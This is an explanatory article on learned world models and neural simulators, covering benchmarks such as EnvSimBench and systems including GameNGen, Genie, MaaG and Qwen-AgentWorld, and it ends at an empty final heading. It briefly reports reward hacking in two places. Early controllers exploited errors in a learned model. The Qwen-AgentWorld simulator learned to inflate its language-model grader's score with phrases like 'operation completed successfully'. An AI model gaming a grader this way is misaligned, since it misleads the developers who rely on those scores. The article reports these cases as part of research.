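# Learned world models and neural simulators in place of hand-written programs, and the risks of their unchecked outputs

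## Hand-written simulators and learned world models

A simulator is a computer program that imitates a system by computing how it changes over time. Weather codes, game engines, virtual test tracks for cars and the sandboxes where programmers try out software are all simulators. For most of the history of computing, people wrote simulators by hand, working out the rules and coding them for the machine to apply step by step. A *world model* is instead a neural network that engineers train on records of a system's past behaviour until it can predict what the system will do next. When such a network replaces the hand-written program, it is called a *learned simulator*, and much research now aims to make that replacement. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gathers 200 works on the subject from 2018 to 2026, of which 163 present a working model.

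### States, actions and observations

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) defines the terms in the usual way. The *state*, s, is everything about the simulated world that determines what can happen next. An *action*, a, is whatever the agent does at a given step, such as pressing a key, setting a steering angle or issuing a command. The *transition function*, T, takes a state and an action to the next state, s′ = T(s, a). Where chance plays a part, T gives a probability for each possible next state.

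An agent seldom sees the whole state. It receives an *observation*, o, such as a camera frame or a line of text. In a card game, for example, the observation leaves out the face-down cards, which are part of the state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it has observed. The policy outputs actions and the world model predicts their consequences, though both may be neural networks. Alternating the two for many steps, with each predicted output becoming part of the input to the next step, produces a *rollout*.

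### A bank with two accounts

Suppose a bank consists of two accounts, A with 100 and B with 50. The state is that pair of numbers. The only action is a transfer, and the transition function fits into a few lines of code:

```
def transfer(state, source, target, amount):
    if state[source] < amount:
        return "Declined: insufficient funds"
    state[source] = state[source] - amount
    state[target] = state[target] + amount
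    return "Transferred. " + source + " now holds " + str(state[source])
```

When an agent moves 30 from account A to account B, the program checks that A holds enough, lowers A's balance from 100 to 70, raises B's from 50 to 80, and returns a receipt. The receipt is the agent's observation, and it shows A's new balance but not B's.

If a learned model trained on thousands of receipts replaces the program, it can print this receipt perfectly and still give the wrong balance for B, 50, when the agent later requests it.

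| | Account A | Account B | Total | Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 100 | 50 | 150 | |
| After it, hand-written program | 70 | 80 | 150 | "Transferred. A now holds 70" |
| After it, learned substitute | 70 | 50 | 120 | "Transferred. A now holds 70" |

Thirty is missing, and the receipt doesn't show this. If the agent later tries to send 60 from B back to A, the program would accept the transfer but the substitute would decline it, so a test inside the substitute would mark a correct plan as a failure.

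Language models make this kind of mistake often. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 400 calls to software tools from 167 small environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. For each call, the models had to predict the text that the tool returns and the changes it makes to the stored data. They received the complete state before the call and the tool's source code, which made the task easier. On calls that changed nothing, the models almost always left the state alone. On calls that did change something, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reproduced the returned text exactly 75.7% of the time but the resulting state only 22.7% of the time. On calls with one or two changes (the account transfer makes two), the seven models got the state right 22% to 50% of the time. On calls with three or more changes, 50% to 64% of the wrong states from four of the models came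 with a flawless text.

These figures need some discounting. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Liu and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning for the main comparison. Exact matching is also strict. Some fields hold clock times that no model could predict, and one wrong timestamp makes the whole state count as wrong, just as a lost balance does.

### How a network learns to predict

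Training starts from logs, long records of what agents did and what the real system returned. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model from the Qwen Team, learned from more than ten million of them. It imitates seven kinds of computer environment, among them a Linux terminal, a web browser and an Android phone. At each logged step the network receives the history so far and the action, and it spreads probability over the possible next observations. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to make the observation that really followed more probable. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) gives the standard objective for text, which is to minimise

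L = −Σ log p(o′ | o, a)

where the sum runs over all logged steps, o is the context in front of the agent, a the action and o′ the observation that came back. If the network gave the true receipt a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.11 to the total. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69. Models that output numbers, such as temperatures or positions, often minimise the squared difference between prediction and outcome instead.

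This formula does not refer to the balance of Account B, so a lost update raises L only at steps where a logged session later displayed that balance or did something that depended on it. If the customers in the logs rarely looked at the receiving account, a network could reach a very low L and still lose the money. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* argues more generally that predicting the next observation does a poor job of capturing the facts that determine a good action when those facts are sparse, implicit or scattered over earlier steps. The Qwen Team partly goes beyond the plain objective. After the first stage of training, it teaches the model to reason before it predicts, then applies reinforcement learning, scoring each prediction with a mixture of graded rubrics and fixed rules.

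Once training ends, the network can run without the real system. During training it makes every prediction from a true history, but in a rollout, as *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes it, its own predictions become the observations that later predictions start from. An invented fact therefore remains in the history and can affect what follows. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes language models that stand in for business software and cite an account that does not exist or make up the amount of a transaction. The rest of the conversation then relies on the invented detail. The paper's remedy is to keep an explicit record of the state next to the model. A fact may enter the record only if it was part of the starting scenario or a permitted action created it.

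Accuracy also depends on the agent's policy. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports how well two world models predicted the replies of *ScienceWorld*, a text game about simple science experiments, while an agent learned to play it. The model that kept training alongside the agent predicted 84% to 86% of replies exactly throughout. The fixed model's accuracy fell from 81% to 68%, probably because the agent's changing policy led to situations that were rare in the early data. These figures are for single-step predictions, with the real game supplying the history before each one.

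The idea is much older than these systems. In 1990 Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict an agent's next inputs, and used it to improve a second network that controlled the agent. He warned that the model might be wrong. At the same conference Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, presented a planner that also learned its world model from interaction. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent without the real environment. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scene from the video game *Doom* where the player dodges fireballs, compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and trained a recurrent network to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A controller with only 1,088 parameters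 then learned entirely from those predictions. In the real game it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, well above the 750 that counts as solving the task. Some earlier controllers, however, had learned to exploit errors in the learned model.

### Latent states, pixels and text

World models differ in what they predict, and the choice decides how much anyone can check afterwards.

Ha and Schmidhuber's 64 numbers are an example of a *latent state*, a compact internal code for what the observation contains. Predicting in this space takes little compute because the network doesn't have to generate an image at each step. A related family, the joint-embedding models, never learns to reconstruct the image. Wang and colleagues cite one of these, V-JEPA 2-AC, which takes about 16 seconds to plan each robot action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with generated images under comparable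 conditions. However, the numbers in a latent state have no labels, so neither a person nor an ordinary program can look up the balance of Account B in it.

Other models predict pixels. Many use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until an image remains. Others produce an image piece by piece, as a language model produces a sentence. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, has a world model that generates camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Its published examples include a tornado and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. People can judge such output by eye, but a frame shows only what the camera sees, and a car that has passed out of view remains in the simulation only if the network retains information about it.

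The third possibility is *text tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write. *Qwen-AgentWorld* predicts text even for phones and desktops, as a structured description of the screen. Software can parse text and compare it character by character with the real output, so single-step errors are easy to count. The text is still only an observation, and *From Word to World* (2025) notes that the true state of a text environment is richer than the description the agent gets. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer's state but may print nothing informative.

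With the hand-written bank, one extra line of code would display B's balance at any moment. Learned simulators almost never let users look up values this way. Wang and colleagues reviewed their 163 working models, most of them built for images or latent states, and found 6 with an interface for querying object properties or physical parameters during a run.

### Why replace a program at all

A learned simulator, despite its errors, is most useful for a system whose rules nobody can write down. Yang points out that hand-coded scientific simulators often diverge from laboratory results because the programmers left out complications in the real process. Robots have the same problem when they move from a simulated room to a real one, and roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap. A network that learns from measurements might pick up effects that no one's equations include.

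Another reason to use learned world models is to save labour. A conventional driving simulator needs people to model the streets, edit the surface materials and calibrate the physics, and much of that work starts again with each new scene. Wang and colleagues list avoiding this work and visual realism as the two fundamental advantages of world models. Liu and colleagues describe the same burden in software, where building practice environments by hand costs too much to cover the variety that agents need.

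Other existing systems work well, but nobody wants to train an agent on them. Yang mentions live user accounts, where an agent's experiments could move real money. The Qwen Team adds irreversible operations and proprietary software with no public version. It also values control over the simulation. A written instruction can make its model simulate a machine whose disk fills up halfway through an installation, so the agent can practise on a failure that real environments seldom produce.

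Whether a learned model is faster than a hand-written program depends on the field. A program that solves physical equations may have to advance in very small time steps, and a network that learns to skip many of them can save a great deal of computation. Yang is cautious even here, writing that learned models of molecular dynamics, the motion of atoms, "hold the promise" of greater efficiency over long time-scales. The argument looks weak for ordinary software. The Qwen Team states that cost reduction is not its motive, and it is hard to see how a model with 397 billion parameters could list the files in a folder at a lower cost than the terminal it imitates.

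A hand-written simulator is hard to outperform when the environment's rules are known and short. In 1990, Schmidhuber compared learned models with what he called a "perfect model", the environment written down as equations. The perfect model needed no training time but required outside knowledge, and it gave the best results in a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

### Verification and validation

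Engineers distinguish between verifying a simulator and validating it. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines *verification* as determining how far a model complies with its requirements and specifications, and *validation* as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses.

Suppose the specification of the two-account bank requires that the total never change and that no balance drop below zero. The code takes an amount from one account and adds the same amount to the other, so with whole numbers a reader can tell without a test that every possible transfer preserves the total. But the code can violate the second requirement. A transfer of −60 from A to B passes the check on funds, since A's balance of 100 is more than −60, and leaves B at −10. Requiring the amount to be positive fixes the program, and a reader can then confirm both requirements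 from the code alone.

This verification does not show that the program matches a real bank. If the real bank charges a fee of 1 per transfer, the program predicts a balance of 70 for Account A when the actual balance is 69. The program then fails validation as a forecast of balances, though it might still pass for a narrower use, such as testing whether an agent checks its funds before paying. A network trained on the bank's own logs could learn the fee without anyone coding it, and would then match the bank better than the program does. But the network has no line of code from which anyone could show that money never disappears, and even a million test transfers would not establish that the next one will be correct.

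Validation also covers only a limited range of inputs. NASA uses the term *domain of validation* for the region of inputs in which a model's responses compare favourably with the reference. A learned bank that proved accurate on transfers below 1,000 has therefore not been validated for a transfer of a million. The reference, or *ground truth*, may be measurements of the real system or the output of a more faithful simulation. If the network's makers check it only against the two-account program, a perfect score means that it reproduces the program, including the omission of the fee.

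## Learned models of games and video worlds

A video game is an unusually complete hand-written simulator. Its programmers chose every rule, and the running program keeps every fact about the game's world in memory. Many times a second, it updates those facts from the player's key presses and draws the result on the screen. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2025) replaced this whole loop of updating and drawing with a neural network for *Doom*, the 1993 shooter from which Ha and Schmidhuber took their fireball scene. A person can play the resulting system, GameNGen (pronounced "game engine"), for several minutes with no game code running.

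### How GameNGen draws the next frame

The state of *Doom* is the contents of the program's memory, and the observation is the picture on the screen. GameNGen works with observations alone. It learns

q(oₙ | o₁ … oₙ₋₁, a₁ … aₙ)

which is the probability of each possible next frame, oₙ, given the earlier frames and the key presses so far. In practice the network receives only the last 64 frames and key presses, a little over three seconds of play. *Doom* stores a value for whether a given door is open. GameNGen has no such value and must work out how to draw the door from recent frames.

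People could not supply enough recorded play to train the network, so Valevski and colleagues first trained an agent to play the real game using reinforcement learning. They kept recordings from the agent's whole training, including its random early attempts, because they wanted variety more than high scores. The network learned from 70 million examples from these recordings. The agent's reward function was the only part of the method designed specifically for *Doom*.

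The network itself is an adapted version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public model that generates images from text. Valevski and colleagues removed the text input and supplied past frames and key presses instead. A diffusion model learns to undo noise. In training, the software takes a real frame x, in compressed form, and mixes it with random noise ε:

noisy frame = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

The number ᾱ sets the mixture, from nearly clean (close to 1) to nearly pure noise (close to 0). If ᾱ is 0.64, a value of 1 in the frame combined with noise of −0.5 becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The 0.5 alone isn't enough to recover the original 1, but the neighbouring values, past frames and key presses make some answers much more likely than others. Training adjusts the network until its estimates are good.

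To draw a new frame, the network starts from pure noise, estimates the clean frame, removes some of the noise and repeats. Image generators usually need dozens of these rounds, but GameNGen needs only four. Each round takes 10 milliseconds, and converting the result to pixels takes another 10, so the game runs at 20 frames per second on one of Google's AI chips. A version trained to finish in a single round reaches 50 frames per second, with some loss of quality.

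### Noise in the history

During play, as in any rollout, the network generates each frame from its own earlier, slightly flawed frames, and each new frame adds more flaws. In one early example, the picture degraded badly after 20 to 30 frames while the player stood still.

Valevski and colleagues addressed this by adding varying amounts of noise to the past frames during training. They gave the network the noise level as an input and still scored its output against the clean next frame, so it learned to draw a clean picture from an imperfect history. Without this step, quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames, whereas with it the picture remains stable over sessions of several minutes.

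Training with added noise corrects visual flaws, but there is little reason to expect it to keep the game's state correct as well. If a frame shows a closed door that should be open, the picture can still be sharp, with no visual flaw to correct.

### What a comparison with the real game can show

Because the original *Doom* program is available, researchers can run it and the network from the same moment with the same key presses and compare the two pictures pixel by pixel. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared difference between two images falls. GameNGen scored 29.4 decibels when predicting one frame from the game's true history, similar to a heavily compressed JPEG. That is a typical error of about 9 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

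The comparison becomes harder to interpret over a rollout. On recordings of human play, a similar model scored 25.1 decibels on its first frame and 19.0 after three seconds. Valevski and colleagues explain that the generated and recorded runs drift apart mostly because the player moves at slightly different speeds in them. A correct view from half a step further down the corridor therefore counts as an error, just as a missing monster does. After three seconds, the score was 20.9 near the game's starting position and 17.5 far away from it, and even at the end of its training the agent had not explored every location.

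Valevski and colleagues also showed ten people short clips of the real game and of GameNGen side by side and asked which was real. The raters chose correctly 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. For three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play, they chose correctly 50% of the time.

This is strong evidence of picture quality but weak evidence that the network tracks the game's state correctly. The ammunition count lasts through long sessions because it is displayed at the bottom of the screen, so the network can copy it from one frame to the next. If one shot used up two rounds, only a rater who was counting would notice. A door that the player opened a minute ago and left behind appears in none of the 64 frames, so when the player returns, the network generates the door with no record of whether it was open. A rater who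 sees the door closed in a three-second clip can't know that it should be open.

The network can often infer from the ammunition and health figures whether the player has already cleared an area of enemies. But if the player keeps firing at nothing, an enemy may appear, because the agent in the recordings usually fired when enemies were there. The raters only watched, so they could not try this. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the weak points, could often recognise the real game after a few seconds of play. A direct test of doors and ammunition would run the same long series of key presses through GameNGen and *Doom*, then compare GameNGen's screen with the values in *Doom*'s memory.

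All of GameNGen's training data came from the finished *Doom* program, so someone still had to write the game first. The model also offers no easy way to make a new game.

### Genie and worlds that nobody programmed

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate new worlds. *Genie* (2024) introduced the first, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on internet video, mainly about 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform games. Such video doesn't show which buttons the player pressed. Without actions, a model can continue a video, but nobody can play it as a game.

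Genie infers the actions from the video. One component compresses the video into tokens. Another, the latent action model, compares the frames before and after a step and represents the change between them with one of a small set of codes. A third, the dynamics model, predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because there are so few codes, each has to represent a kind of change that recurs across many videos, such as a character moving right. After training, the player, rather than the latent action model, chooses the code.

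*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) writes Genie's step as z′ = F(z, a), where z is a latent state and a is a code for the inferred action. This has the same form as the transition function of a hand-written simulator, s′ = T(s, a), but nobody assigned a meaning to z or a. Each code's effects are consistent enough for a player to learn them by trying it. However, training doesn't tie codes to buttons, and a code may stand for any change that helps predict the next frame.

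The first Genie produced one frame per second. Genie 2 turns a single image into a three-dimensional scene, and Google DeepMind (2024) presented it as a source of endless new worlds for training and testing agents. Genie 2's scenes could in theory last up to 60 seconds but often broke down much earlier, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*.

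From the beginning, such models had trouble preserving places that left the screen. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, described *Oasis*, a playable imitation of *Minecraft* that generates each frame from the one before. Whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, *Oasis* replaced the surroundings with new ones, because a frame showing only sky or ground contains no record of the rest of the landscape. Willison noted that the Genie 2 model at least partly solved this problem.

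*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that responds in real time, at 24 frames per second and 720p, and keeps a world largely consistent for several minutes. When the user returns to a place, the model can use what it generated there up to about a minute before. It does this without an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter consider an advantage because worlds generated frame by frame are more dynamic than those built on a fixed 3D representation. The user can also type in an event, such as a change in the weather. Waymo's driving simulator is an adaptation of Genie 3.

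### Genie 4

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version on October 27, 2026. This version adds sound, makes physics and human movement more realistic, and works more closely with Gemini, Google's family of language models. Users can edit a world while they are in it. 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test video in which a mouse in a suit sits at a Victorian tea table. When the user types that the mouse grows wings and then that it flies, it takes off and lands on a coffee cup.

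When a typed event involves several steps, Genie 4 relies on the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* (Gangwar, 2026), Gemini breaks the request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user intervenes. 凤凰网 gives the example of a kitchen fire, after which smoke should appear, the sprinklers should start and people should react. In a conventional game, a programmer would have to write that sequence. Here Gemini proposes it and checks whether Genie 4 has generated it, and no fixed rule connects fire with sprinklers.

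Reports of how long a Genie 4 world lasts disagree. Gangwar writes that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3, while Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives around a minute of continuous interaction. According to 凤凰网, the doubling is only relative to the public trial version of Genie 3, which was limited to 60 seconds partly because long sessions used so much computing power. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had already reported a few minutes for the research version.

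Google DeepMind lists several limits of the model. Objects and visual details can change or drift, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complex edits or as the user moves around. Simulating interactions between several independent agents remains a research problem. The model does not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and written text is often legible only if the user's description included it.

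### Nothing to compare an invented world with

GameNGen and Genie 4 both predict frames, but only GameNGen imitates an existing game, *Doom*. If GameNGen draws a closed door, anyone with a copy of *Doom* can check whether the door should be closed. When Genie 4 generates a castle from a sentence, there is no original program or real castle to check the number of towers against, so the next frame has no ground truth.

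Even when a generated world has no original, viewers can sometimes prove a mistake by comparing the world with the description that produced it or with its own earlier frames. In *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, Popular AI (2026) reports that viewers made both comparisons with Google's launch videos. They spotted a second castle that appears as the camera moves and a tower that changes from square to round within about ten seconds. In another scene, a motorcyclist who had no helmet acquires one, though the published prompt specified a male driver without a helmet. These are informal sightings from an online forum, so they don't provide an error rate.

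Such checks catch contradictions, but a consistent world can still be wrong. Starling Lab (2026), at Stanford, gave Genie 3 a 1930s photograph of migrant workers and explored the resulting scene. It looked like further documentation of the place, but everything beyond the edges of the photograph was synthetic. The scene contains no evidence of what the real street behind the photographer looked like. The same caution applies to physics. Popular AI points out that a watermelon may burst believably in one clip while mass and momentum vary between runs, and that Google's launch examples include no benchmark against measured motion. Controlled experiments are needed to test whether video models learn physical laws at all.

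How much this inconsistency matters depends on the use. A film-maker trying out a shot may not mind an extra tower. But if an agent is learning to find its way back to a room, a tower that appears and disappears makes the task partly impossible, and researchers can then learn little about the agent from its failures.

### Keeping the score and the map outside the network

One way to keep a model from forgetting places is to store them outside the network. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Model as a Game* with *Traveler*, a tiny game made for the purpose. The player moves a black square left or right past a row of coloured buildings. When the square crosses an empty space, a building of random colour appears there and the score rises by one. The building should still be there if the player comes back.

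The colours are random, so no single next frame is correct, and Chen and colleagues therefore rejected PSNR against the original game as a measure. But whatever the colours are, the rules of *Traveler* require that one crossing adds exactly one point and that a building the player has seen doesn't change. A plain frame-predicting network broke both rules. In one run, the score went from 27 to 29 after a single crossing. In a version of *Pong*, the score went from 75 to 76 and then to 70.

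In the paper's system, MaaG, a small network called LogicNet predicts whether a scoring event is happening. If it is, ordinary code adds one to a stored score and passes the digits to the image network, which only has to draw them. The digits on the screen matched the stored score 99% of the time, as measured by text-recognition software.

The system stores places in an external map, a long picture of everything seen so far. Before each frame, it cuts out the part of the map around the player, somewhat wider than the screen, and gives it to the image network as a guide. It then finds where the new frame best matches the map to locate the player, and adds whatever is new. Microsoft Research's *MaaG* compares this to having both GPS and an atlas. The map search takes 0.015 seconds per frame and hardly slows the game, which runs at 10 frames per second.

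Chen and colleagues compared the network with and without these additions in runs of 256 frames. Score accuracy ranges from 0 to 1. Place consistency is the PSNR between a newly revealed area and the map's record of it, so it does not apply to *Pong*, which has no map.

| Game | Score accuracy, network alone | Score accuracy, with MaaG | Place consistency, network alone | Place consistency, with MaaG |
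|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Traveler* | 0.32 | 0.91 | 16.2 dB | 33.6 dB |
| *Pong* | 0.09 | 0.68 | – | – |
| *Pac-Man* | 0.27 | 0.61 | 13.5 dB | 18.6 dB |

For *Traveler*, the change in place consistency means the typical error falls from about 40 brightness levels to about 5. The score figures are not fully comparable, because Chen and colleagues took MaaG's score from the stored record but had to read the plain network's score off the screen with text-recognition software. This probably makes little difference, since MaaG's screen and record almost always agree.

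MaaG's addition is exact, but LogicNet, which is learned, decides when to add, and it can still miss a crossing or report one that didn't happen. Similarly, a program for the two-account bank might never lose money in a transfer but sometimes overlook a customer's request for one. MaaG can also lose track of where the player is when a long stretch of buildings looks alike, because the new frame fits the map in several positions. And since the map records each place as it last looked, it suits buildings better than a monster that keeps moving after it leaves the screen.

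People can also inspect and edit the stored score and map. A designer can draw a map in advance, and in a test with *Traveler*, the generated views matched it. GameGAN, an older system, also had an external memory, but it stored latent features that designers could not read or change.

This control depends on knowing the game's rules. Chen and colleagues could store the score of *Traveler* because they knew that the game had a score and which event changed it. A user who types a sentence into Genie 4 has specified neither, so a person or another model would first have to select which facts about that world must persist.

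## Neural networks that stand in for software

Ordinary software keeps track of far more information that isn't on the screen than *Doom* does. A terminal, the window where programmers type commands and read the replies, shows a few dozen lines at a time, while the files, settings and running programs behind it can fill a disk. Researchers have tried two ways of replacing such software with a neural network. A video model can draw the computer's screen frame by frame, as GameNGen does for *Doom*, or a language model can write the text that a tool, database or terminal would have returned. Some developers now use the second method to train AI agents.

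### A video model as the computer

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, propose a machine without an operating system or installed programs. One network would do the computing, remember the results and draw the screen. The group works at Meta AI and at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, and includes Schmidhuber, who was already training networks to predict an agent's inputs in 1990. Two equations describe the machine:

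hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, uₜ)

xₜ₊₁ ~ G(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the current picture on the screen, uₜ is what the user does at that moment, and hₜ is the network's internal record, which Zhuge and colleagues call the runtime state. F updates the record, and G turns it into a probability distribution over possible next pictures. The machine then samples one of them (shown by the ~ sign).

When a user types a command that creates a folder on an ordinary computer, the file system stores the folder, and the screen shows a new command line that doesn't mention it. In a neural computer, F has to encode the folder in h and preserve it through every later update, or it will be missing when the user lists the directory ten minutes later. F has the same role as the transition function in a hand-written simulator, but nobody decides which numbers in h represent the folder.

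Zhuge and colleagues built two prototypes, one for terminals and one for desktops, by adapting Wan2.1, a public video generator. The compressed video frames serve as h. For the terminal, they gathered 823,989 short clips, about 1,100 hours, from asciinema, a website where programmers share recordings of their sessions, and had a language model describe each clip. A second collection, made by scripts that typed commands into isolated machines, contains roughly 78,000 everyday sessions, such as installing a package, and 50,000 sessions of arithmetic in Python. They trained a separate network on each collection. Given the first frame and a description, each network generates about five seconds of video.

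The generated frames look like a terminal, with readable text and plausible colours and scrolling. Zhuge and colleagues also ran text-recognition software on the frames and compared the output with the real sessions. After 60,000 training steps on the scripted collection, 54% of the characters and 31% of the lines were correct. The line figure somewhat understates accuracy because it counts a line in the wrong position as wrong, but few people could work at a terminal with about two-thirds of its lines wrong.

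How closely the video matches the original depends heavily on the description given to the network. The network scored 21.9 decibels on PSNR, a measure of picture similarity, when the description summarised what happens in the clip, and 26.9 when it transcribed the screen's text and colours. The more detailed description already contains much of what the terminal is about to print, which a real terminal isn't given in advance.

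The desktop prototype imitates a Linux desktop with a web browser, a calculator and a few other programs. It learned from about 1,400 hours of random mouse and keyboard activity and 110 hours in which Anthropic's Claude used the computer to carry out tasks. Training on the 110 hours alone produced better video than training on either of the two random collections. The network had difficulty placing the mouse pointer. When it received the pointer's position as coordinates, it drew the pointer in the right place only 8.7% of the time, and a richer encoding of the coordinates raised this to 13.5%. When it received a small picture of the pointer in the right place for every frame, accuracy rose to 98.7%.

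The prompts and actions for both prototypes came from recordings, not from users responding to the screens the prototypes generated. These tests therefore can't show how a neural computer would behave after a user acted on a wrong screen.

### What the arithmetic test measured

A sum typed into a terminal has one right answer, so it is a convenient test of whether the network computes anything. Zhuge and colleagues gave the terminal prototype 100 arithmetic problems that it had not seen in training, and it got 4% right. The original Wan2.1 got none right, Google's Veo 3.1 got 2%, and OpenAI's Sora 2 got 71%. When they rewrote the prompts, which they call reprompting, and left the network unchanged, the prototype's score rose to 83%.

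The training data suggest that better instructions helped the network draw correct answers rather than revealing an existing ability to do arithmetic. In about half of the arithmetic sessions, the description included the correct answer, because Zhuge and colleagues wanted the network to learn to draw the result reliably. They acknowledge that reprompting can supply stronger hints in the same way, or even leave the calculation to a separate text system. If the prompt contains 391, the network can draw "391" after "17 * 23" by knowing the shapes of the digits, without multiplying.

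Zhuge and colleagues therefore interpret the 83% as evidence that prompts can steer the network and that it faithfully draws their contents. They call current models "strong renderers and conditionable interfaces rather than native reasoners". Similarly, one of their three possible explanations for Sora 2's score is that a language model works out the answer before the video model starts. A prompt containing a wrong answer would help to separate rendering from calculation, because a network that only renders would draw the wrong number, while one that calculates might correct it.

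People run programs to get answers they don't have yet, so if another system must calculate every result first, the neural computer only displays answers. Zhuge and colleagues describe the prototypes as a first step and list reliable symbolic processing and the stable reuse of learned routines among the unsolved problems. They also want a mature neural computer to change its behaviour only when someone explicitly reprograms it, which ordinary use of a stored program already guarantees.

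### Language models that answer for tools

A language model can replace software using text alone. The agent issues a command, and the model writes the reply. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguish such neural environments from symbolic ones, which an AI system writes as code for an ordinary computer to run. Researchers also use language models as sandboxes for testing whether agents behave safely.

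*Qwen-AgentWorld*, for example, uses a neural network in place of the real system. Before a session, the model receives a description of its role, the commands the agent may use, some sample exchanges and, optionally, the machine's starting state (installed packages, folder layout and free disk space). At each step it also receives the session so far and the agent's latest command. It reasons about what the real system would do and then writes a reply, which is all the agent sees. The model has no disk or database of its own, so if the agent lists a folder thirty commands after deleting a file from it, the model must find the deletion in the session history and leave that file out.

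A neural network can simulate software well. In one case, an agent requested data from a web server on its own machine and passed the result to a program that formats it. The model simulating these programs inferred that the server had never started because Node.js, which it needed, was missing. The request would therefore get no response, so the model predicted the specific error message that the formatting program gives when its input is empty.

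The Qwen Team also built a test, AgentWorldBench, from 2,170 steps that other agents had taken in real environments. Another language model, GPT-5.2, compares each predicted reply with the real one and grades it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The larger version of *Qwen-AgentWorld* averaged 58.7 out of 100, just above GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Before its simulator training, the same model scored 54.7. The trained model did worst on web search, with 37.8, because search results depend on facts that the interaction history doesn't contain.

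Under this average, a reply earns credit for looking right. A banking reply in perfect format with a wrong balance would lose points for factual accuracy but keep most of the others. During training, the simulator also learned to raise its grade from the language model by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which did not improve its predictions. The Qwen Team responded by adding fixed rules that check part of the data exactly and by giving the grader stricter instructions.

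### Checking the stored data against executed code

Running the real software avoids these problems because it gives both the correct reply and the correct stored data. Liu and colleagues ran it for all 400 tool calls in *EnvSimBench*, which showed the gap between GPT-5.4's replies and its stored data. They scored the reply and the stored data separately, and each had to match exactly.

All seven models scored 99% or 100% for state on the 100 calls that change nothing. The table shows the results for the other 300 calls. Its last column comes from a second run in which the models could reason before answering.

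| Model | Text correct | State correct | State correct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3% | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 81.7% | 21.3% | 22.0% |

Reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek's state score but barely changed the other models' state scores. Claude and MiniMax had low text scores largely because of formatting, since they often returned only the message without the structured record that the tool wraps around it. With reasoning on, Claude's text score rose from 12% to about 61%, but its state score rose only two points. A developer who checked only the replies would have thought the simulator had improved greatly.

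The models' accuracy falls sharply as a call makes more changes. Liu and colleagues later assembled a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The models predicted 53% to 81% of the states correctly when a call made one change, 22% to 39% when it made two, and 1% to 6% when it made five. The decline is uneven because a call can make many changes that follow one pattern. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar counts as ten changes, but every model tested on that call predicted the state correctly.

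Among calls with three or more changes, 23% to 28% of the wrong states involved an unpredictable value, such as a clock time, that exists only once the program runs. Even if a fairer test did not count these as errors, most of the failures would remain.

Some of the errors are inventions. In one call, an agent submitted three wildlife sightings, and the real tool accepted them. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected all three for invalid latitudes, including 38.75, a valid latitude close to Lisbon's. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within one minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. The tool's code, which every model was given, contains no rule that would reject the sightings. An agent trained on these replies would learn that a correct action fails.

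A wrong state is harder to notice when the reply is correct, and for some models this happens more often than the 50% to 64% that Liu and colleagues report. On the 250 calls with three or more changes, GLM-5 got the state wrong 208 times and the text wrong 52 times. At least 156 of the 208 wrong states (75%) therefore came with a correct reply, since at most 52 could have come with a wrong one.

### A correct reply over a wrong state

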